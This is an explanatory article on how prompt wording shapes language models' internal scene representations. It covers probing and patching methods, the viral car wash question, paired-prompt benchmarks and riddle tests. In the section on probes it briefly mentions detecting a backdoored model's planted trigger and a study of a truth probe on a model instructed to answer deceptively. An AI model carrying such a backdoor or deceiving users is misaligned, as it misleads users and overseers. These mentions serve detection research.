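# How the wording of a prompt affects a language model's internal representation of a physical situation

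## What it means for a model to represent a described scene

People often describe a physical situation to a language model and ask what to do. One prompt that spread on social media in February 2026 reads: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The distance is the most conspicuous detail, but it hardly matters to the answer. To answer correctly, a model has to work out from the words alone that the car is now somewhere near the user and that it must be at the car wash to be washed.

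The prompt never mentions that the car must come along, and an unstated requirement like this is called a hidden constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that most models miss this one and recommend walking. The answer alone does not show why. The model may never have represented where the car was, or it may have done so and still based its answer on the short distance. It may also have rated the two answers almost equally, with "walk" slightly ahead. Similarly, if rewording the prompt changes the answer, the new answer alone does not show whether the model now represents the situation differently or only produces a different word.

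One account of what there is to represent comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to a running record of the situation. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes this record as a set of objects, their properties and the relations between them. If a story about Janet, Jack and a toy top adds "she gave it to him", Jack now has the top and Janet no longer does, even though the story doesn't state that she lacks it. The record also has gaps. The story hasn't established the top's colour, so it might be purple. In the car wash prompt, the car's present location is a similar gap, which most readers fill without noticing.

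*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the term "situation model" for much the same thing, a coherent representation of agents and events. Its behavioural test is whether, after a story in which someone moves an item, the language model gives the item's final location a higher probability than its starting location, as it should if its situation model is accurate.

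A language model's internal state consists of numbers, and its representation of a scene is whatever in those numbers carries information about the objects, their places and their conditions. This is a weak sense of "represent". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter one from the philosopher Harding, who requires that a pattern of activity carry information about something and also that the system use that information for its task. A model that meets only the first requirement could have correct information about where the car is and still wrongly advise walking, because it doesn't use that information.

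### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and it revises the list in a long series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, give the revision as a sum:

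new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list of numbers, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each list separately. Each layer adds to these lists, so information from an early layer can persist through many later layers, even if no later step uses it.

In most chat models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state for the first "car" in the prompt cannot contain information about the 50 metres, which are mentioned later. Anything the model infers about where the car has to be must be represented in the hidden states of later tokens, so many researchers read the hidden state of the last token. The model uses that token's final-layer state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

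If a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.9 and "drive" 0.1, the ratio is 9, and its natural logarithm, about 2.2, is the log-odds in favour of walking. At zero, the two answers are equally likely. These logarithms are measured in nats, and a fall of one nat divides the underlying probability or ratio by about 2.72. Here, the ratio would fall from 9 to about 3.3, and "walk" would still be more likely. A rewording can therefore change a model's preference a lot without changing its answer, while a tiny shift near zero can flip the answer. Researchers set thresholds for this reason. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) decided in advance to count an intervention as a repair only if it moved the log-odds by more than one nat.

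### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from hidden states. To test for the car's location, a researcher might write a thousand short texts, half with the car at home and half with it at a garage, and record the hidden state of each text's last token. The researcher then fits the probe by finding weights W and an offset b such that softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, gives the right location as often as possible, and tests it on texts not used in the fitting. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to read the state of a described world in roughly this way.

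Researchers can score a probe by its accuracy or by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves normally until a trigger in its prompt activates a planted fault. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

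A probe with enough capacity may score highly because it has learned the task by itself, for instance by memorising which words go with which labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed tag drawn at random. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

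Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. *The Model Says Walk*, by Li and colleagues, uses the word differently, for how much more often a model answers with the action a constraint requires when the constraint applies than when it does not.

A control task guards against a clever probe. It cannot show that the model does anything with what the probe finds.

### Changing a hidden state

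Researchers test whether a hidden state affects a model's answer by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. One method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the copied activations carried information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where that information matters.

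Copying an internal state from a run where the model answers correctly into one where it answers incorrectly tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the correct answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the correct answer, corrupting one has no effect, so that component appears unnecessary even though it is sufficient.

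Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. This locates the parts of the model that handle the leader, but misses the parts that determine that the answer should be a country. This limit is convenient for studying wording, because when two prompts differ in a single phrase, a patch can carry over only the effects of that phrase.

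Steering adds a direction to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. To find a direction for the car's location, for example, researchers commonly take the mean hidden state over texts where the car is at the garage and subtract the mean over texts where it is at home. They then add a multiple of this difference, v, to the hidden state h of a new text, giving h + αv, and check whether the model now answers as if the car were at the garage. Barez and colleagues count a consistent shift as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that the added direction may change several things at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

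Patching raises a similar concern. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a change in behaviour after an intervention does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. A good patching result is still much stronger evidence than a good probe result that the model uses a representation, but it does not prove that the researcher has identified that representation correctly.

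### The gap between decoding and use

A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present in new sentences 78 to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probes were right only 60 to 63% of the time. Similarly, a probe for the location of a car could succeed just because the word "garage" can still be recovered from the hidden state.

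The information a probe uses can also overlap only partly with the information that drives the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden states into simpler components, called features, and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe, and 1% for random features. The probe therefore picked up some information that affected the answer, but most of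 the features it weighted heavily had little effect.

A state can also affect a model's output even when a probe can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts shapes. In the model's middle layers, a probe found only weak traces of the total in the image patches containing objects, yet activation patching there could change the answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the same image patches with over 90% accuracy, but activation patching had no effect. An image counter is very different from a chatbot answering a question about a car wash, but the result shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a state plays no part.

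### Four kinds of wording change

Different kinds of rewording should have different effects. Some change the facts of the scene, and these should change both the model's representation of the scene and its answer. For example, if the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home and walking is the right answer. *The Model Says Walk* contains a scenario in which changing "couch" to "lamp" removes a constraint and reverses the action that human raters prefer. Two prompts that differ by one small edit like this are called a minimal pair. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference in response must come from the edit.

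Other edits introduce a premise without stating it. "Why did the glass break again?" presupposes that the glass broke before, and a question about driving the car home from the car wash implies that the car is already there. How a model should handle such a premise depends on whether it is true, and the prompt may not provide a way to check. Some edits do the reverse and state what readers previously had to infer. For example, Li and colleagues add that the couch is "far too heavy to carry".

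An edit may also add a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In the control version of the same scenario, the couch has a light gray fabric cover. A good representation of the scene would include the cover, so it is fine for the hidden states to change, but the advice should stay the same. The clause about fabric also matches the clause about weight in length and position, so comparing them separates the effect of a clause's meaning from the effect of adding any clause.

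Finally, an edit can change only the question or the form of the answer, such as by replacing "walk or drive" with "drive or walk", or a free reply with a choice between A and B. The described scene stays the same, so it gives no reason for the answer to change.

Real prompts easily mix these kinds. In an earlier set of questions by Li and colleagues, the version of the car wash prompt meant to make the constraint explicit also asked how to get the car there. Because both the hint and the question changed, either change could explain a better score.

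### Three places where the effect can lie

When a rewording changes the answer, the cause may lie in the scene representation, with the hidden states encoding the fact that the car has to be at the car wash under only one wording. The hidden states may also encode that fact under both wordings, but the model may use it in the decision under only one. Or the cause may lie in the choice of the answer word, when the model converts what it has computed into scores for possible words and one word scores highest.

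Letter counting is an example of trouble at that late stage. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families whether a letter occurs one, two or three times in a word. The models did little better than chance. Probes could read letter information from the early and middle layers, and the researchers traced much of the failure to a few components in the last layers that lowered the right number's score. One could also call this a failure of use, and the border between the two kinds of failure is not sharp.

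Even a wrong final answer can leave the right one recoverable from the scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) sets this out with a chain of inequalities. Let Z be the correct answer, R the last hidden state, S the scores for the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the top score. Writing H for the uncertainty that remains about Z once one of these is known,

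H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Each step can lose information but cannot add any. Suppose a model always ranks "walk" first, but its score for "drive" rises whenever driving is correct. Its scores are then enough to identify the correct answer in every case, even though it always answers "walk". So a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers would not show that the scores lack information.

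The conclusions a study of wording can support depend on which of these three places it can tell apart. A changed answer could come from any of them, and log-odds measure the size of the shift without locating its source. If a probe reads the car's location equally well under both wordings, the model probably has not lost that information, but the probe does not show whether the model uses it. If the probe works on only one wording, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may have moved to another token or taken a form the probe cannot read. Patching and steering provide evidence about whether the model uses the information, within the limits that Lin and Liu describe. *The Model Says Walk* relies mainly on paired prompts, so Li and colleagues confine their claims to behaviour. When they call a model right for the wrong reason, they mean that it stops answering correctly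 when the constraint is removed.

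## The car wash question and tests with paired wordings

Kévin, a Mastodon user, posted the car wash question on 15 February 2026 after trying it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 943 comments there, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). One of the main themes was the frame problem, an old AI puzzle about how a system could know which unstated facts matter to an action. Sceptics elsewhere took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

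A much larger test followed four days after the original post. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through the gateway of a company called Opper. Each had to pick "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 picked "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 varied. Kimi K2.5, which had picked "drive" on the single run, did so in only five of the ten.

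People get the question wrong too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the models did better than that over their ten runs.

A correct answer could also come with strange reasoning. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten reruns, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. A count of correct answers would include the single run, although its reasoning had nothing to do with where the car was.

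### Answers from newer models

On 3 May 2026, chorrocks collected 51 answers from public chat interfaces for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. chorrocks used a shorter wording that told the models only that the car was dirty and the carwash was 100 feet away, so they also had to infer that the user wanted to wash the car. Twenty-one of the answers failed outright. For OpenAI's models, the result depended mostly on whether "thinking" was on, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Every GPT model failed with thinking off, four of them in exactly the same words, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in OpenAI's own product but passed in Microsoft's Copilot, where chorrocks had added sentences telling it not to search and to use only its own reasoning. Either the different product or the added sentences could explain the pass.

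Opper has since opened a site where several models answer the same question. Its polls are undated, but all came after the February test. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models given the original wording answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In a smaller poll, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "walk", while Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered "drive". Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all answered "drive" when Opper asked a reworded version. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, all answered "drive" on the grounds that the car has to be there. That poll has one answer per model and doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models of December 2026.

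Newer models seem to get this question right more often. But the question and its answer have circulated widely online since February, so the training data of later models may include both. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. To test whether a model has worked out that the car must come along, a researcher needs questions the model hasn't seen, preferably each paired with a version in which the requirement no longer applies.

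### Distance sweeps

Li and colleagues started with seven open-weight models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They appended the word "Final:" to each prompt and recorded s, the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" as the next word. The models wrote no text, so they could not reason through the question first. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8 nats. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability on all six, with an average of −2.4 nats.

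The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop depends on the distance, so the coffee shop score should start high and fall as the trip gets longer. Distance should make no difference for the car wash, because the car has to be there. If that requirement determined the model's answer, the car wash curve would be a flat line below zero. If the purpose of the trip had no effect on the score, the two curves would coincide.

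None of the seven models produced a flat line. In each, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, but lower down, roughly as

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − c

where d is the distance and c, the average gap between the curves, ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 nats depending on the model. So the purpose of the trip did affect the answer. It made driving more likely at any given distance, but it did not stop distance from mattering.

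Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the seven models, had the largest gap, a shift of 10.1 nats that divides the odds of walking by about 24,000. The model still favoured walking to the car wash at 10 metres, with a score of +12.8, or odds of about 360,000 to one, compared with +26.7 for coffee. But the shift did shorten the distance at which the model switched to driving, from 10 kilometres for coffee to 1 kilometre for the car wash.

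GPT-OSS-120B shows the reverse, a correct answer with a small gap. It preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, but its gap was only 2.5 nats, one of the smaller ones. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with (+0.9 for coffee at 10 metres), so a small shift was enough to reverse it. Its correct answer therefore may not reflect an understanding of the problem. In Wunderlich's test, which worded the question differently and gave the model room to reason, it said "drive" in one of ten runs.

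The formula is only approximate. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of the curves by their correlation, which was between 0.80 and 0.97 for the car wash, but two curves can correlate well even when one is much steeper than the other. Qwen3-4B's gap was 13.9 nats at 10 metres, well above its average. The researchers got similar shapes when they repeated the sweeps with a gas station and a tire shop, but the tire shop is a doubtful case. The answer key has the user drive there on a flat tire, which the researchers' own benchmark gives as an example of something one can't do.

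Other constraints had a stronger effect. In one further sweep, the user had to get a large purchase home, and the distance varied. In another, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, and its price varied. Four of the six models chose the workable option at every distance, and five did at every price. Their curves still varied somewhat with distance or price, but the constraint shifted them far enough that the answer never changed.

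The first version of *The Model Says Walk* gave more prominence to its estimate that distance influenced the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. Li and colleagues had replaced either the distance or the goal in the prompt and measured how far the score moved. They now treat the result only as a qualitative ranking, because the ratio depends heavily on the replacement text. Both figures match the results for the most drastic replacements, which changed "100m" to "100km" and getting the car washed to buying a coffee. Multiplying the distance by a thousand is a much bigger edit than changing the errand. With vaguer substitutes, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio for Qwen3-4B drops from 8.7 to 2.0. For GPT-OSS-120B it drops to 0.5, so the goal mattered more than the distance.

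### Five hundred questions

To see whether the problem extends beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave them to 14 models, ten times each. Every prompt with a hidden constraint combines it with a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price. The constraints fall into five families. Presence constraints require an object to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. Capability constraints rule out means that can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot. Validity constraints concern violated preconditions, scope constraints concern services a business doesn't offer, and procedure constraints concern steps or opening times.

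Across the 14 models, average accuracy on the basic questions was 61.5% for presence constraints and between 82% and 93% for the other four families. The car wash question belongs to the hardest family, so results on it understate how well models handle unstated requirements in general. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy fell from 84% with a weak cue to 76% with a medium one and 70% with a strong one.

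The benchmark also included 141 rewrites that removed the constraint, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. In a sample of 100, the rewrites differed from the originals by ten words on average, and only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs by the researchers' later standard, which limits the set's usefulness. The scoring was also flawed, because the language model that graded the answers had instructions that described what each item was testing. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade later questions using a shared description of this kind, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong. For example, the description said that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and GPT-5.4 applied this to questions where the rule didn't hold.

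### One hundred pairs and a measure of selectivity

Li and colleagues rebuilt the test around 100 pairs with tighter controls. Each pair has an Active version, in which the constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which one small edit removes it, such as changing the couch to a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four preferred one action in the Active version and at least four preferred the other in the Removed version. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between the two actions.

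Call the action that the constraint requires the constraint-heavy one. It is driving in the car wash question, and often the more laborious option. Let pA be the share of Active questions on which a model chooses it, and pR the share of Removed questions on which it makes the same choice. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action on every Active question, so pA is 1.000. It also chose that action on 18.4% of the Removed questions, where people preferred the alternative, so S = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816. S is 0.804 − 0.394 = 0.410 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867 for the human raters.

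| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| A model that always picks the constraint-heavy action | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The last row shows why the test uses pairs. A model that answers "drive" to everything would get full marks on a test made up only of car wash questions, even without taking into account that the car has to be there. On a paired test, it would get the gift card question wrong by answering "drive" there too.

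Real models are somewhere in between, and a simplified case shows how much an unpaired test can overstate their performance. Suppose a model takes proper account of the constraint in a fraction k of the scenarios, and in the rest picks the constraint-heavy action at a fixed rate b in both versions. Then pA = k + (1 − k)b and pR = (1 − k)b, so subtracting gives S = k. The bias b inflates the unpaired score but cancels out of the paired one. By this estimate, Llama 4 Scout takes account of the constraint in about 41 of 100 scenarios, although it gets 80% of the Active questions right. The scenario counts are consistent with this estimate. The model's most frequent answer switched in the right direction in 41 pairs, stayed constraint-heavy in 39, stayed with the shortcut in 19 and switched in the wrong direction in one.

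Pairing also changes the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Active score of the ten models but only the fourth-best selectivity. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-OSS-120B on the Active questions but had slightly worse selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the human raters means little. The human figure is also probably too high, because it comes from the same ratings that were used to decide which pairs to keep.

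Models again did worst on presence constraints. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other family. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, while GPT-5.4 chose the required action 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

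Each pair had two further versions, one that stated the constraint, such as the couch's weight, and one that added an irrelevant clause of the same form, such as its fabric cover. Compared with adding the irrelevant clause, stating the constraint raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, largely because they had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference to any model. The models that missed constraints could therefore often use the relevant fact when the prompt stated it.

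### Adding facts and instructions to the prompt

Jo ran a similar test on the car wash question itself, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres. Jo kept the question the same, varied the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), and ran each version 20 times. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving, and a prompt casting it as an expert adviser made no difference.

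In another version, the adviser prompt also said that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. With the car's location supplied, accuracy rose from 0% to 30% (6 of 20 answers). The increase is probably not due to chance, but most answers were still wrong. If the missing location were the only reason the model failed, supplying it should have helped more.

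The model did much better with a reasoning template called STAR, a method for preparing job interview answers that covers the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. With the adviser prompt and STAR but no facts about Sarah, it got 17 of 20 right (85%). With the facts added, it got 19. Jo traces the gain to the Task step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures the task was about the person. Once the model has written the sentence about the car, it can draw on it in the rest of the answer.

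This pattern is consistent with the template making the model write down a requirement it would otherwise have missed. It fits almost as well with the model favoring one answer early and then wording the task to match. Jo also didn't test a version of the question in which walking was correct, such as one where Sarah is going to buy a gift card, and STAR might have led the model to recommend driving there too.

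The STAR template worked much less reliably inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short STAR prompt alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside the system prompt of Jo's interview-coaching app, which ran to more than 60 lines, the same template produced none out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

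That is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also gave the model a job candidate's persona, limited most answers to 30 to 60 words and added strict rules about numbers. Jo didn't remove these one at a time or run Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR. The answers with the second profile are more informative, because 7 of the 20 mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but 5 of those 7 still didn't recommend driving. Another 4 answers recommended driving without mentioning the requirement.

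Li and colleagues tried comparable instructions on their pairs, asking four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. The last of these is close to STAR's Task step. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only DeepSeek R1 with the goal breakdown showed an improvement in selectivity that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, a gain of 0.041. Most of the four models had little room to improve on the Active questions, so this doesn't contradict Jo's result on a model that started at zero.

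An unpaired test can miss the harm an instruction does. Another instruction asked the model to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions barely moved, but it began to apply constraints that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. On the older 500-question benchmark, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts it got right ten times out of ten from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

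### Users' own experiments

Many people have tried rewording the question. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* describes ChatGPT switching to "drive" after the writer changed the request to "I want to get my car washed". On Hacker News, a commenter who got "walk" from GPT-5.2 suspected that the question was too vague about the car's location, and asked again with the location stated. In April 2026, chorrocks recorded a response in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". By May, the model still treated the question as a riddle but kept the correct answer, "drive".

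These are anecdotes, mostly with one answer per wording, and a model can answer the same wording differently each time. Another commenter on Hacker News (2026) got "drive" from Claude Opus 4.6 and then "walk" from the same model in incognito mode. On a later repeat, it answered "drive" in both modes. MotorBiscuit's fix doesn't generalise. Li and colleagues used the phrase "I want to get my car washed" in their main wording, and six of the seven open models they tested still preferred walking.

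### Where the model puts the car

A model could answer "walk" for two different reasons. It may wrongly assume that the car is already at the car wash, in which case walking there makes sense. Or it may not represent the car's location at all, and treat the question as being about a person, an errand and a distance of 50 metres.

Some of the models' explanations read as if the car were already at the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". The first ChatGPT answer that MotorBiscuit quotes suggests walking there and driving back after the wash. A Mistral model told chorrocks that walking would avoid getting the "clean car dirty again", which gets the car's condition wrong as well. But a model that has chosen "walk" still has to produce an explanation that fits, and it may place the car at the car wash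 only at that point. The explanation therefore doesn't show what the model represented when it chose the answer.

The distance sweeps are weak evidence in the other direction. If the car were already at the car wash, the user couldn't drive it there, so a long trip would be no reason to choose driving unless a second vehicle was available. Yet all seven models leaned more towards driving as the distance grew, just as they did for coffee. One would expect this from a model that treats the trip as an ordinary errand and doesn't represent where the car is. The evidence is weak because the researchers read the scores before the models could write any reasoning, and at that point a model may not have a consistent scene in either case.

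Rewording the prompt to say that the car is in the driveway doesn't show whether the model had the wrong location for the car or none at all, because the added information should help in either case. If it doesn't help, as in 14 of Jo's 20 trials, the model may have taken in the location and failed to use it, a possibility that researchers have examined with probes and patching. Asking the model where the car is has a similar drawback, because the question may prompt it to work out a location that it hadn't represented before.

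## Premises that users state or take for granted

Phil Nguyen, who posts comic videos of conversations with chatbots, told several of them that a friend had given him a cup. "The top is sealed and the bottom is open", he said, and asked how to drink from it. An ordinary cup fits this description when it is upside down, and he could drink from it by turning it over. According to IBM's article on the car wash question, the chatbots all said that drinking from the cup was impossible. ChatGPT called it a "gag gift or novelty cup" and didn't change its answer when Nguyen showed it a photo. When he turned the cup over on camera, ChatGPT said that it "must be one of those reversible cups".

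Everything in Nguyen's description is true, but "top" is ambiguous. It can mean whichever end is uppermost, or the end with the rim, which people still call the top when the cup is standing on it. The first reading describes an ordinary cup turned upside down, while the second describes a cup whose rim has been sealed and whose base has been removed. Asking how to drink from it makes the second reading seem more likely, because few people would ask that about a normal cup. But the defective cup would also hold water once turned over, so choosing the wrong reading can't fully explain a wrong answer. A model could represent the defective cup accurately and still fail to use the fact that cups can be turned over.

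An earlier version of the question explicitly described a damaged mug. In a comparison on the site of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, apparently from August 2025, the user has a ceramic mug with its opening "welded shut" and its bottom "cut off". Two of the eleven answers suggested turning it over. Others suggested using a long straw, repairing the mug with food-safe epoxy, or using it as a plant pot. One called drinking from the mug "physically impossible" but recommended it as a pen holder, because the "sealed top becomes the functional bottom". That answer suggested turning the mug over to hold pens but not coffee. It also suggested standing the mug on its open end, so it may not reflect any consistent picture of the object.

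Later models did better. In a poll by Opper about a glass "closed at the top and open at the bottom", Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 said from the start that one could drink from it by turning it over. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 first voted no, then changed their votes after reading the other models' arguments. GPT-5.4 made the same switch in another Opper poll, in which the user called the glass "really weird". In a third, about a "strange drinking glass", Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that it was an ordinary glass held upside down. The polls are undated but are from 2026, judging by the models included.

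In its first answer, GPT-5 rejected turning the glass over on the grounds that this would contradict the stated condition. So it had considered the solution but treated the glass's current position as a rule.

The later successes are hard to interpret. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says the cup question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. Several correct answers in Opper's polls also describe it as a classic lateral thinking puzzle. A model that recognises the riddle may give the expected kind of answer without working out which way up the glass is.

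### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading was enough to answer it. They did this to separate recognising a riddle from understanding it. In one of the originals, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, which is possible because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the horse is tied to a post but the food is only 3 metres away, so the horse can walk over to it.

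Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 questions ten times each with their thinking modes off. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. One hundred people, who answered six questions each, did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had invented an unnecessary trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy dropped the least between the two sets. The other eight models each looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

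The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the original riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word, which some models did almost perfectly for up to 43% of the riddles. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This pattern is consistent with familiar wording triggering a remembered answer. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain it, since an easy riddle should be easier in both versions.

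Looking for a trick can make sense, because many of the altered riddles still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests that something about them is puzzling. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the habit may be statistically reasonable, given how riddles usually work, but argue that the models still aren't checking whether a trick is needed. People read the same closing question and mostly answered literally. The human score on genuine riddles is harder to compare with the models', because the researchers dropped trials in which a person already knew the riddle. The results also may not hold with thinking turned on, which made a large difference to OpenAI's models on the car wash question.

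A matching control for the cup would be a glass open at both ends, where turning it over doesn't help. A model that recommended turning over both the cup and the glass would have recognised the riddle without keeping track of the openings.

### False claims taken for granted

The description in the cup question is true but misleading. Users also ask questions that contain false claims, and models seem to handle some of these fairly well. *BrainBench* (2026), a commonsense test that sorts its questions by type of trap, reports average accuracy of 75.8% on questions with a false premise, compared with 51.7% where the trap is a default assumption and 40.0% where it is an implicit physical constraint. Scores on the false-premise questions varied widely between models, with two Claude models scoring 100% and GPT-4o Mini scoring 7%.

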